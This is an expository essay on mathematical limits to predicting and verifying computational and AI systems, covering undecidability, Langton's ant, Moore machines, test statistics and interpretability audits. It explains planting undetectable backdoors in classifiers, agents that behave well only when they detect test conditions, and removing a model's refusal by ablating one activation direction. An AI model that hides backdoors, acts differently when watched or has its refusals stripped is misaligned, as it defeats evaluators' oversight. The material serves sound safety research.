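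But real agents have limited memory, and their owners can stop them after an hour. The run then has to end, so the question is decidable again. In this case it is also easy to answer. An agent that counts upwards from 1 won't get past 2⁷¹ in an hour, and Barina's check covers every number below that, so the folder is safe. Predicting the agent remains hard because it could receive so many different instructions.

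Alfonseca and colleagues assume a superintelligent machine that can simulate a universal Turing machine and whose input may be as complex as the state of the world. Their theorem holds under those assumptions, but it rules out only a checker that judges every program correctly. A checker that may also answer "not proven" can be right every time it approves a program, and a cautious operator could refuse to run the rest. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification works only for heavily restricted programs, such as train scheduling, and that a superintelligence restricted in that way couldn't help with problems like epidemics or climate change. That may be true, but it is a judgement about usefulness that they don't prove.

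In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that any one finite machine is decidable, though the computation may be impractical. But a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot implies that no procedure can decide, for every statement, whether it holds in finite structures of all sizes. Gumbau Mezquita thinks an AI that rewrites itself needs a guarantee covering all sizes, because nobody knows which machine it will become. He also proves that no algorithm can determine, for all self-modifying programs, whether a safety property will still hold after the next rewrite.

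These results, too, concern methods that must work in every case. Designers could let a system rewrite itself only when the change comes with a proof of safety. Such a system would be less general by Gumbau Mezquita's definition of general intelligence, which includes open-ended self-modification, but how much that loss would matter is a practical question.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* goes further, concluding from theorems by Kurt Gödel and Turing that powerful enough AI models will show "irreducible and unpredictable behavior". Undecidability alone can't support that conclusion. Modern spreadsheets can also run arbitrary programs, so some questions about them are undecidable, yet accountants can predict that a column of figures will add up correctly.

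### Langton's ant

Irreducibility is a different obstacle from undecidability, and a toy system shows how it arises and how it can end. In 1986 the computer scientist Chris Langton described an imaginary ant on an endless grid of white squares. The ant turns right on a white square and left on a black one, then switches the square's colour and moves forward one square.

Say it starts facing north. It turns right, paints its square black and steps east. The new square is also white, so it turns right again and steps south. It then steps west and north in the same way. After four steps it has painted a two-by-two black block and is back where it started, but that square is now black. So on the fifth step it turns left, paints the square white and steps west. Three more right turns bring it back to the starting square a second time, after eight steps.

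For the first few hundred steps, the pattern is fairly neat and often symmetrical. Then it becomes a disordered blot and stays that way until around step 10,000, when the ant starts repeating a cycle of 104 steps forever. Each cycle moves the ant two squares diagonally, leaving a band called the highway.

People found the highway by watching the ant on a screen, and could then prove that it never ends. The ant is heading into squares it has never visited, and at the end of each cycle the squares it is about to meet look just as they did at the beginning, so the same 104 steps have to follow. Anyone can now predict that after another 10.4 million steps, which is 100,000 cycles, the ant will be 200,000 squares further on in each of the two directions.

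Leonid Bunimovich and Serge Troubetzkoy proved in 1992, by reasoning alone, that the ant can't stay inside a bounded region, whatever the starting pattern. If it did, some arrangement of the colours and the ant would eventually recur, because a bounded region allows only finitely many. The rules also fix what the previous step must have been, so the ant would have to repeat a single loop for ever, revisiting every square in it. It would always enter the rightmost square in the loop's top row from the same side, either from the left or from below, because it makes a quarter turn at every step and so alternates between sideways and up-and-down moves. If it enters from the left, it has to turn right to stay in the loop, so the square must be white. The ant then paints the square black, so on its next visit it turns left and leaves the loop over the top. If it enters from below, it leaves to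 the right by the same reasoning.

Every finite starting pattern that people have tried eventually leads to the highway, but nobody has proved that all of them do. Anahí Gajardo, Andrés Moreira and Eric Goles showed in 2002 that, with suitable starting patterns, the ant's path can compute any circuit of "and", "or" and "not", and that with infinite patterns it can simulate any Turing machine. Some questions about those infinite patterns are therefore undecidable, even though the ant's rules can be written in two sentences.

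### Irreducibility and its critics

The ant's first 10,000 steps may be computationally irreducible. No one has found a shortcut past them, but no one has proved that none exists. The highway that follows is clearly reducible.

Stephen Wolfram's 2002 book *A New Kind of Science* made the idea of irreducibility well known. He suspects that it is common in nature as well as in computers. He links it to undecidability through questions about endless runs, such as whether a pattern of cells will die out, start repeating or grow for ever. Running one of his patterns for 36 steps was enough to find out, but for others no number of steps may be enough.

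In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram applies the idea to trained networks. He used very simple stand-ins for them, grids in which each cell follows one of two fixed rules. To train a grid, he changed one cell's rule at random, kept the change if the result was no worse, and repeated this many times. One task was to make a pattern last exactly 50 steps. Training succeeded, mostly with tangled arrangements that he couldn't explain. A person could have solved the task by placing a single cell with the second rule correctly, but training usually didn't find that solution. He concludes that people can expect "limited pockets of computational reducibility" in trained systems, but no "general narrative explanation" of what they do.

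His experiment is good evidence that training can miss an explainable solution even when one exists. It is weaker evidence that the solutions training does find have no explanation, because he mostly relies on seeing no mechanism in the pictures, and an irreducible process would look the same as one that nobody has understood yet.

Even if he is right, irreducibility wouldn't matter much for a single prompt, since a forward pass is quick. A shortcut is useful when it covers many inputs at once or a long agent run.

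Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, argues that irreducibility, on any of its usual definitions, doesn't guarantee unpredictability. Some people define irreducibility through the halting problem, but that definition implies only that no single method of prediction works in every case. Several methods could still each work in many cases.

Others define irreducibility by how fast the number of steps grows. Tabatabaei Ghomi gives the example of bacteria that double every generation. Counting them by adding each new bacterium takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions over n generations, or more than a million for 20 generations. Doubling the total each time takes 20 steps, and repeated squaring takes about five. Suppose squaring were impossible, so that doubling had the best possible growth rate. A program that doubles but wastes some time at every step would have the same growth rate, so it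 would also count as irreducible. Yet a program without the wasted steps would finish first and could be used to predict the slower one's result. On this definition, irreducibility guarantees unpredictability only as n approaches infinity.

A third definition uses problems at least as hard as the NP-complete ones. Finding the shortest route through 100 towns may be infeasible, but computer scientists have fast methods for finding a good one.

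Prediction can also remain possible if people accept less detail. In 2006 Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied one-dimensional cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells where each new row depends on the one above. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and looked for a simpler rule that the blocks follow. Their examples included Rule 110, which Matthew Cook had proved can run any program. Tabatabaei Ghomi reports that this coarse-graining can turn Rule 110 into Rule 0, under which every cell becomes white.

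Rule 0 is useful as a forecast because it amounts to a statement that certain blocks never appear again, and many safety questions are about whether something can ever happen. A reader can check a similar fact about Rule 110 by hand. If 1 is black and 0 is white, the block 01010 can't appear after the first row, whatever program Rule 110 is running and however long it runs. Under Rule 110, a cell becomes 0 if the three cells above it are 000, 100 or 111, and otherwise becomes 1. Trying each possibility shows that the only five cells that can produce 010 beneath them are 11100. The block 01010 contains 010 twice, overlapping in the middle, so it would need two copies of 11100 above it, the second shifted two places along. The fourth cell in that row would then have to be both 0 and 1, which is impossible.

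The critics seem right about averages and rough forecasts. A person who can't predict a chess program's next move may still know that it will beat them. Their reply is less useful for finding out whether any prompt would make a model write sabotaged code, because a single exception would matter and a coarse description might omit it. Even an irreducible system such as Rule 110 can have short proofs that certain things never happen, but there may be no such proof for the behaviour somebody is worried about.

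### Unexpected behaviour in sorting programs

Some researchers think very simple programs do things that their rules don't account for. In 2023 Taining Zhang, Adam Goldstein and the biologist Michael Levin published a study of sorting algorithms, which are standard procedures for putting a list in order. Normally one program controls the whole list. The researchers instead gave each number its own copy of the rules, so its swaps depended on the numbers that copy could compare it with. The lists still got sorted, and the method worked fairly well even when some of the numbers were broken and couldn't move. Sometimes a list became less ordered for a while before the sorting got past a broken number, which the researchers compared to delayed gratification.

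They also mixed numbers that followed different algorithms. Partway through the sorting, numbers with the same algorithm tended to cluster, although no rule refers to a neighbour's algorithm.

The code can imply the clustering even though nobody wrote it in, as a list of four numbers shows. The list starts as 4, 3, 2, 1, and each number moves left past its left-hand neighbour whenever that neighbour is larger. The odd numbers are fast and make all their moves before the even ones start. First 3 passes 4, and then 1 passes everything, which gives 1, 3, 4, 2, with the two fast numbers together and the two slow ones together. Then 2 passes 4 and 3, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4. Fast and slow numbers alternate at the start and at the end, but the difference in speed alone separates them completely halfway through.

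The cause in the study may be different, because its algorithms differ in more than speed. But if someone reran one of its lists from the same starting order, with the numbers acting in the same sequence, the same clusters would form. The delayed gratification doesn't require foresight either. Each number follows a local rule, and following it doesn't always raise the researchers' score, which measures the order of the whole list. So the researchers, like the people who first watched the ant, found consequences of the rules that nobody had thought to look for. If simulation is the only way to derive these consequences, they would be weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, but they would still follow from the rules.

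### Behaviour planted so that nobody can find it

Someone can also deliberately hide a behaviour in a network. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir consider a customer who pays an outside company to train a classifier. A dishonest company can deliver one that works normally but contains a backdoor, which lets anyone with a secret key change the answer for any input by altering that input very slightly. For some kinds of network, they prove that no efficient method can tell the tampered version from an honest one, even with all the weights and the training data.

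The proof assumes, as modern encryption does, that no efficient method can solve certain mathematical problems. Someone with unlimited computing time could find the backdoor, so it does follow from the weights. The result for people who can see the weights covers only fairly simple networks whose structure is partly random, which excludes commercial large language models. A second construction works for any classifier, but it hides the backdoor only from people who test the network without looking inside. Both constructions need a deliberate attacker, and the proof gives no reason to think that ordinary training would hide a behaviour this well.

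Within those assumptions, this is a clear case of someone having the complete program but being unable to learn what it does. Ordinary testing wouldn't help the customer either, because a randomly chosen input has almost no chance of setting off the backdoor. Knowing the training recipe might help. In the version that survives inspection of the weights, the company tampers with the random numbers that go into the network, so a customer who supplied those numbers and could verify the training would be safe from that tampering. In 2024 Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that, for some kinds of model, a customer can remove a backdoor without finding out whether there was one.

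## Mathematical limits on inferring rules from observed behaviour

Inferring a system's rules from its behaviour is also hard, because any finite record of that behaviour fits many different rules, some of which lead to something new in the next case. A family of integrals shows that such a change can surprise even people who have the full formula.

### A pattern that breaks at the eighth case

The function sinc(x) is sin(x) divided by x, with the value 1 at x = 0. Its integral from 0 to infinity is π/2. The integral is still π/2 if sinc(x) is first multiplied by sinc(x/3), or by both sinc(x/3) and sinc(x/5). The first seven integrals in this sequence, up to the one that includes sinc(x/13), all equal π/2 exactly. The eighth, which adds sinc(x/15), is smaller than π/2 by about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹, so the two numbers are the same to ten decimal places.

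*Some Remarkable Properties of Sinc and Related Integrals* (Borwein and Borwein, 2001) derives exact values for integrals of this kind. *When random walkers help solving intriguing integrals* (Trizac, 2020) reports that people noticed the break in the pattern while benchmarking computer algebra packages and at first blamed a bug.

*Surprising Sinc Sums and Integrals* (Baillie, Borwein and Borwein, 2007) gives a formula for the integrals that can be read as a probability calculation. Suppose a walker starts at 0 on a line and takes a random step of up to 1/3 in either direction, then one of up to 1/5, then one of up to 1/7 and so on. The integral is π/2 multiplied by the probability that the walker finishes no more than 1 away from the start. If the steps stop at 1/13, the walker can get no further than 1/3 + 1/5 + … + 1/13, which is about 0.955, so the probability is exactly 1. The next step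 raises the maximum to about 1.022, so the walker can finish more than 1 away, but only by going the same way every time and taking nearly the longest possible steps. The chance of that is about 1 in 68 billion. Someone who simulated a billion walks would have a 1.5% chance of seeing it happen at least once.

Replacing 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on with 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on gives a series of integrals that all equal π/2, however many factors they have, because the fractions never add up to more than 0.645. The first seven integrals in both series have the same value, so those results don't show which series will later stop equalling π/2.

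Some patterns hold for much longer before failing. Baillie and colleagues also summed the products over the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on instead of integrating them. If N + 1 is the number of factors, the sum in the original series is exactly 1/2 less than the integral for every N up to 40,248, and for no larger N. With the reciprocals of the prime numbers, the same relationship first fails when N is around 10¹⁷⁶. Baillie and colleagues write that anyone who merely tested examples "would almost certainly never find" a failure.

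These examples show what an explanation can add to a record of results. Nothing in the seven successes indicates that the eighth case will fail, but someone who knows about the walker can see that the fractions already total 0.955 and predict the break without computing another integral. The examples are famous because they are unusual, so they don't show that most patterns break eventually.

### What an experimenter can work out from outside

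In 1956 Edward Moore studied what people can learn about a sealed machine by pressing its buttons and watching its lamps. The machine has a finite number of internal states. Each press moves it to another state, and the state determines which lamps are lit. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment, some other machine would give the same results in that experiment but different results in a longer one.

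For example, a machine with one button and a lamp might keep the lamp dark for 100 presses and light it on press 101. To do that, it needs more than 100 states to count the presses. A machine with at most 100 states must return to an earlier state by the hundredth press, and it then repeats the same loop forever. So if the experimenter knows from another source that the machine has at most 100 states, seeing the lamp stay dark for 100 presses is enough to prove that it will never light.

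The job takes much longer when there are more buttons. A lock with ten buttons needs only seven states to recognise a six-digit code, one for each number of correct digits entered so far, but an experimenter who knows this may still need a million presses to find the code. The number of possible states also doubles with each added bit of memory. A machine with 1,000 bits can have about 10³⁰¹ states, so knowing this upper limit doesn't help in practice.

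A neural network is in one respect easier to study than Moore's machines, because anyone who has the network's file can restart it from the same point as often as they like. Pressing a button on one of Moore's machines changes its state, so one test can spoil the next. Moore described a four-state machine whose starting state no single experiment can always reveal.

In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner who sees an endless stream of examples will eventually settle on the right rule. The learner guesses a rule after every example, and succeeds if at some point the guesses become correct and stop changing. Suppose the rule determines which strings of letters belong to a language, and a teacher labels each string as in or out. The learner can go through a list of possible rules, always guessing the first one that fits every example so far. The examples eventually rule out every wrong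 rule listed before the right one, so the learner succeeds. But the learner never finds out that it has succeeded, because the next example could refute the current guess.

The learner can fail altogether if the teacher shows only strings that belong to the language. Suppose the language could be any finite set of strings, or the infinite set "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on. A learner that keeps guessing larger finite sets will never reach the infinite one. If the learner instead guesses the infinite set at some point and the language is finite, no later example will show the mistake. Behavioural evaluation is closer to the case with labels, since a tester sees what the system does with every input they try.

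Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner can always identify a finite-state machine's behaviour exactly if it can ask two kinds of question. It can ask what the machine does with any input, and it can submit its current guess to an oracle, which either confirms the guess or supplies an input on which it is wrong. The number of questions grows fairly slowly, as a polynomial in the number of states and the length of the oracle's counterexamples. Without the oracle, a lock with a long code could again take an exponential number of questions.

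Nobody has a ready-made oracle for a trained network. Someone with the weights could try to prove that the guess matches the network on every input, but verifying claims about all inputs is slow. In 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav built an approximate oracle for recurrent networks, which read their input one piece at a time and carry activations forward. The oracle used a simplified map of the network's internal states. The method found strings that one of their networks misclassified, even though that network had classified every training and test string correctly.

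Angluin also considered replacing the oracle with random tests. The learner's guess is then probably right about most inputs of the kind it has tested.

### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple rule for how much a clean run of random tests is worth. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that N tests will produce no failures is (1 − p)ᴺ. If this is less than 5% for some value of p, a clean run would be surprising, so testers who get one can reject that value with 95% confidence. The borderline value is the solution of

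(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/N

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If people then use the system 100 million times, a rate at that limit would mean about 100,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower or even zero, but the 3,000 tests can't show that it is. Lowering the limit to one failure in 100 million uses would take about 300 million tests without a failure. A single failure in the original 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 158,000 failures in 100 million uses.

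The rule holds only if the tests are independent and randomly sampled from what users will do. A team that writes 30 prompts and rewords each one 100 times also has 3,000 tests. If rewording makes no difference to whether the system fails, the team has learned only as much as it would from 30 tests, and the limit is about 1 in 10. The limit also doesn't apply to inputs from a different distribution, and no number of tests brings it down to zero.

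People who have other reasons to expect a low failure rate, such as a proof based on the model's weights, can draw a stronger conclusion than the rule alone supports.

### The same outputs from different mechanisms

Outputs can reveal even less about how a system works inside. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Same behavior, different mechanism* with two tiny networks. Each has four units, which are on or off and all update together. In the first network, each unit switches on if an odd number of the other three are on. The second is a chain in which each unit after the first copies the one before it. Units in both networks sometimes switch to the wrong state. An experimenter sets the first unit, which is the input, and reads an output unit two steps later.

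In the chain, the signal passes through two copying units, each of which is right about 69.7% of the time. The output matches the input if both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.697² + 0.303², or about 57.8%. In the looped network, the output unit combines three units, each of which has combined the input with two of the other three starting values. Each of those values is counted twice and cancels out, leaving only the input. These four units are each right between 78% and 85% of the time, and their combined mistakes reduce the output's agreement with the input to the same 57.8%.

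No number of tests of this kind can tell the two networks apart. But if the experimenter also records one internal unit, about 17 trials are enough to reach odds of 20 to 1, even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials. He and colleagues also prove that for every looped network of this type, there is a network without loops that gives the same outputs at any one chosen delay.

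Someone who only ever reads that output after two steps has no reason to care which network they have. The difference matters to someone who wants to alter the network or use it in another way, and for theories about what goes on inside a system. He and colleagues chose these networks to study integrated information, which measures how much of a system's influence on itself is lost when someone cuts it into parts. One contested theory identifies it with consciousness. The looped network has 0.28 bits of integrated information and the chain has none, so their outputs at this delay are no evidence of whether a network has any.

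### The price of a claim about mechanism

He and colleagues go on to ask how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a system's insides. They call a procedure a certificate if it decides when to stop and assert the claim, and asserts a false claim with probability at most α, however long the experiment runs. The cost depends on how easily experiments can distinguish the real mechanism from the most similar one for which the claim is false. They call this the information distance, D*:

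D* = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σ wₐ × KL(Pₐ, P′ₐ) ]

Here a is a type of experiment, and wₐ is the share of trials the researcher spends on it. Pₐ is the distribution of results from the real mechanism, and P′ₐ is the distribution from an alternative mechanism, θ′, that would make the claim false. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount of evidence one trial gives for the real mechanism over the alternative. It is zero when both mechanisms would give the same results equally often. The minimum is for the alternative hardest to rule out, and the maximum is over mixes of experiments, which gives the best mix.

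If D* is zero, no certificate can assert the claim more often than its permitted error rate, however much data the researcher collects. This is the position of someone who wants to show that the looped network isn't a chain by reading its output after two steps. If D* is above zero, any certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs, on average, at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials, using the natural logarithm. He and colleagues prove that a well-designed experiment gets close to this minimum when α is very small.

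The rule of three is a special case. Suppose a system never fails, and testers want to show that its failure rate is below p. The closest alternative is a system that fails with probability exactly p, and each test without a failure gives −ln(1 − p) of evidence against it, which is about p. With α at 5%, ln(1/α) is about 3, so the testers need about 3/p tests.

Looking inside the system doesn't help if the researcher records the wrong parts. In a looped four-unit network, if one unit is left unrecorded, mechanisms whose integrated information differs by up to 1.13 bits can produce identical data. The maximum for any four-unit system is 1.21 bits, so the recordings can leave the amount of integrated information almost completely undetermined.

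### Circuits in equally accurate networks

He and colleagues also trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s, and looked for circuits in them. All 30 networks reached 100% accuracy.

To find out which units carry the running answer, He and colleagues copied activations from one run to another. Suppose the network reads 110, which is even, in one run and 100, which is odd, in another. The researchers copy some units' activations from the second run into the first, and the network then reads 010. If the copied units carry the running answer, the output should change from "odd", the answer for 110010, to "even", the answer for 100010. The researchers tested every set of units on all 512 combinations of strings to find the smallest set that worked more than 90% of the time. That set contained two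 units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

So networks with the same perfect score can differ inside, but circuit sizes exaggerate some of the differences. If a network's best pair of units works 91% of the time, its circuit size is two, but if the best pair works 89% of the time, the size is three or more. He and colleagues found networks whose circuit size changed in this way during training while their accuracy stayed the same.

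A claim also takes more interventions to establish when the true success rate is closer to the threshold. If the best set works 94% of the time, showing that it beats 90% takes at least 293 interventions on average. At 92% the minimum is about 1,260, and at 91% about 5,230, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the minimum. The certificates that He and colleagues ran needed between four and five times these minimums.

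Some differences are too large for the choice of threshold to explain. He and colleagues compared GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, with five models of the same design that other researchers had trained. In one test, a sentence mentions Mary and John and then says John gave a drink to somebody, and the model should continue with "Mary". All six models did this correctly at least 98.9% of the time. He and colleagues looked for the attention heads, the components that move information between places in the text, that carried the answer. In GPT-2 small, the best pair from the 14 most influential heads worked only 47% of the time, while in each of the other five models a single pair worked more than 90% of the time. Those five differed from one another only in their random starting points, yet a threshold of 95% gives three of them a circuit of two heads and the other two a circuit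 of three.

Researchers often test several candidate circuits on one batch of prompts and report the success rates. The best candidate's rate tends to be too high, because that candidate may just have been lucky. With 100 prompts, He and colleagues found that 38% of the time this method accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, it still did so 16% of the time. Their certificates accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 simulated audits.

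They then audited seven larger language models, with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion weights. They searched for small candidate sets of heads and used a pilot run to estimate how well each set worked. Before the main test, they wrote down claims of the form "at most k heads are enough" and predicted how many interventions each would take. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. For 89% of the claims, the number of interventions fell within the predicted range.

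In one case, three Qwen2.5 models recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. The middle-sized model needed exactly two attention heads, and the other two needed exactly three. For the largest model, showing that some set of three heads was enough took 100 interventions, while showing that no pair was enough took 331,456.

The difference arises because one working set proves the first claim, so the researchers can ignore all the sets they never tried. For the second claim they have to rule out every pair, and a model with 576 heads has 165,600 pairs. Two interventions are enough to rule out a pair that never works, because a pair that worked at least 90% of the time would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time. Two interventions for every pair comes to 331,200, which is nearly all of the total.

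Likewise, a single prompt can show that a dangerous behaviour can be triggered, but showing that no prompt triggers it requires ruling out every prompt. The researchers ruled out pairs of heads one by one, but there are far too many prompts to do the same.

He and colleagues ran the same kind of audit on refusals. In five models that usually refuse harmful requests, they certified that refusing depends on one direction, a particular pattern across the model's activations, using 120 to 200 interventions per model. With the direction removed, the models refused at most 1.4% of harmful requests, down from between 65% and 91%. The researchers could not have discovered this dependence by counting refusals, however many requests they tested.

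The 5% error rate applies to each certificate separately, so it alone would allow several of the 220 claims to be wrong, although every certified set also passed a check on fresh prompts. The researchers ran each live audit only once and used a compressed version of the largest model. The circuit tasks all had one-token answers, and the circuits show which heads carry the answer to the end of the prompt, not how the model finds it. Each certificate covers only the kind of prompt the researchers drew at random, so one for questions about capitals doesn't cover other questions.

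### Tests that a system can recognise

So far, the system's behaviour hasn't depended on whether anyone is testing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, drops that assumption. The paper is about alignment, meaning roughly whether a system behaves as its developers intend in every situation, including those they never test. It proves a theorem with three assumptions:

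- The evaluators see the system's behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
- The system can respond to signals that are correlated with being tested, such as the format of a prompt.
- There are two possible systems that behave identically in all the tested interactions and differently in some others.

So no result of the test can show which of the two systems the evaluators have. This follows almost immediately, because the third assumption already supposes that an indistinguishable pair exists. The theorem is therefore useful mainly as a precise statement of what someone has to deny to treat a passed test as proof of alignment. Santos-Grueiro says that the theorem isn't a universal impossibility result and that behavioural tests are still indispensable.

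The paper illustrates the problem with simulated agents that have to cross a grid without falling into lava. In the tests, the safe route always had blue guardrails, but in normal use it had them only half the time. One agent always tried to avoid the lava. Another took the safe route when it detected plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut when it didn't. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In normal use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. The second agent behaved differently in tests because it responded to the guardrails, which didn't require any concept of a test.

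A few tests without guardrails would have exposed it. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns one fixed set of tests at a time. For any finite set, some badly behaved system could pass, much as Moore proved for his sealed machines. But no such system could pass every set, because it will fail any test that includes a case where it misbehaves, and the practical difficulty is thinking of that test.

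Changing the second assumption makes more difference. If the system has no information about whether it is in a test, it can't behave differently on that basis. Santos-Grueiro turns this into a bound. Let I be the mutual information between what the system can observe and whether it is being tested, which measures how much its observations give away. If tests and normal use are equally likely, then

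V ≤ √(2I)

where V is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any response or group of responses. With I measured in natural units, a value of 0.005 means that no such probability can differ by more than 10 percentage points. A company could get a low value by testing on a random sample of real users' prompts with its usual software around the model.

The bound is much weaker for rare behaviour. Guaranteeing that the probability of writing sabotaged code differs by no more than one in a million requires a leak of I < 5 × 10⁻¹³, and no tester could realistically confirm that the leak was that small. Even with no leak, the rule of three would limit what a finite number of tests could show.

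The third assumption fails if the range of possible systems is narrow enough. For example, systems too simple to respond to context could not form such a pair. Knowing that the range is narrow would therefore help, as knowing the number of states did with Moore's machines. One could argue that training favours simple solutions and so avoids behaviour that depends on whether the system is being tested. Santos-Grueiro replies that ordinary training doesn't reliably exclude such behaviour. Researchers have measured evaluation awareness in real language models, though a model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave worse outside it. The theorem doesn't establish how often training produces systems like those it describes, which is an empirical question.

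Finally, evaluators could record the system's activations as well as its outputs. They may then find that two systems that pass the same tests compute their answers differently. This works only if the difference shows up in the activations recorded during the tests, and if evaluators can tell which computation is the safe one. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current interpretability tools can guarantee either.

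## Small systems that have been taken apart completely

An explanation of a system's insides is hard to check unless somebody already knows how the system works, or the system is so small that a computer can try every input. A few systems meet one of these conditions, including an old computer chip and some small networks that researchers trained on algebra exercises.

### A microprocessor with a known design

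*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) treated the MOS 6502 chip as if it were a brain. The chip ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Another team had removed its casing with acid, photographed it under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches, are connected. A simulator based on this wiring was accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The recordings produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

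Electrical engineering students learn a good explanation of how such a chip works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, perhaps by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The circuit that adds consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the usual methods of neuroscience would produce this explanation.

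They forced each transistor in turn to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. (These published figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, and one that only Donkey Kong needs out of these three games might also matter for a fourth. Someone who knew nothing about the chip might wrongly conclude from these results that it contains transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

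The recordings were misleading too. Some transistors switched more often when the latest pixel had a certain brightness, but the five that Jonas and Kording display have no direct role in setting brightness. Averaging the activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were only a by-product of its computation. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of sums, but when the chip ran Pitfall, the test missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method reduced all the activity to six patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but the matches fall far short of the engineer's explanation.

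Jonas and Kording had a description of the chip complete enough to simulate everything it did, but they could not use these methods to work out an algorithm from it. However, they only watched games start up, for ten seconds each, and never ran their own code. They think ablation would have told them more if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running. Knowing that chips contain adders would also have helped, because they could then have searched for one. The study seems to be better evidence against collecting data without a hypothesis than against examining a system's internals.

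Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes trying the same methods on trained networks, because they resemble brains more than a chip does and researchers can still record and alter every part. Lindsay considers it an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, since people who already know the answer may credit a method with leading them to it. Researchers would instead have to test their explanation by predicting the result of a new experiment and then running that experiment.

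### Adding numbers on a circle

The best-known explanation of a trained network is of one that does modular addition, in which sums wrap round as they do on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to do this with 113 in place of 12. The network was a transformer, the kind behind modern language models, but it had only one layer and about 226,000 weights. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, so a computer can easily test them all.

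Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles and selects the answer whose angle matches the total. For a smaller sum, 3 + 4 modulo 5, this method should give 2, because 7 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

The numbers 0 to 4 sit at equal distances round a circle, 72° apart, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are the coordinates of the point on the circle. For 3 these are −0.809 and −0.588, and for 4 they are 0.309 and −0.951. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

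cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = −0.250 − 0.559 = −0.809

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = −0.182 + 0.769 = 0.588

The combined angle is 504°, or one full turn plus 144°, which is the angle for 2. The network finds this answer by scoring each possible answer with cos(A + B − C), where C is that answer's angle. The score is 1 if C lines up with the combined angle and lower if it doesn't.

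The network also does the calculation on other circles, where the same numbers appear in a different order. On a second circle in this example, each number is 144° further round than the last, so 3 is at 72° and 4 is at 216°. The network adds the scores from all the circles.

| Possible answer | Score with 72° steps | Score with 144° steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
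| **2** | **1** | **1** | **2** |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

On the first circle alone, the right answer scores 0.69 higher than the closest wrong answers. With both circles, the gap is 2.5. Extra circles matter more when there are 113 numbers, because on any single circle the closest wrong answers score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail uses five circles.

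Nanda and colleagues noticed that the network's weights and activations rose and fell in regular waves, worked out the algorithm from that pattern, and then tested it against the network. A sum of five cosines, one for each circle, accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores across all pairs and answers. Removing any one of the five circles from the scores sharply increased the network's error. Keeping only the five circles reduced the error by 70%, so the parts the explanation leaves out were slightly harming the network's performance.

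The fit is a little looser for the individual units. In the network's hidden layer, 433 of the 512 units closely follow a simple formula based on a single circle. Replacing those units with the formula raised the error by only 3% and didn't change any answers. The other 79 units fit less well, so the stated algorithm is a very good approximation to the program but not an exact copy.

The explanation also showed something about training that test results had hidden. The network trained on 30% of the pairs and soon got all of those right, but it kept failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it fairly suddenly began to get nearly all of the rest right too, a pattern called grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the circles had been forming since about pass 1,400. The network had also memorised the training pairs, and test performance jumped only when training,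 which favours small weights, removed the memorised answers. But to measure this progress they had to know which five circles the finished network would use, and they say they have no general way to predict when such jumps will happen.

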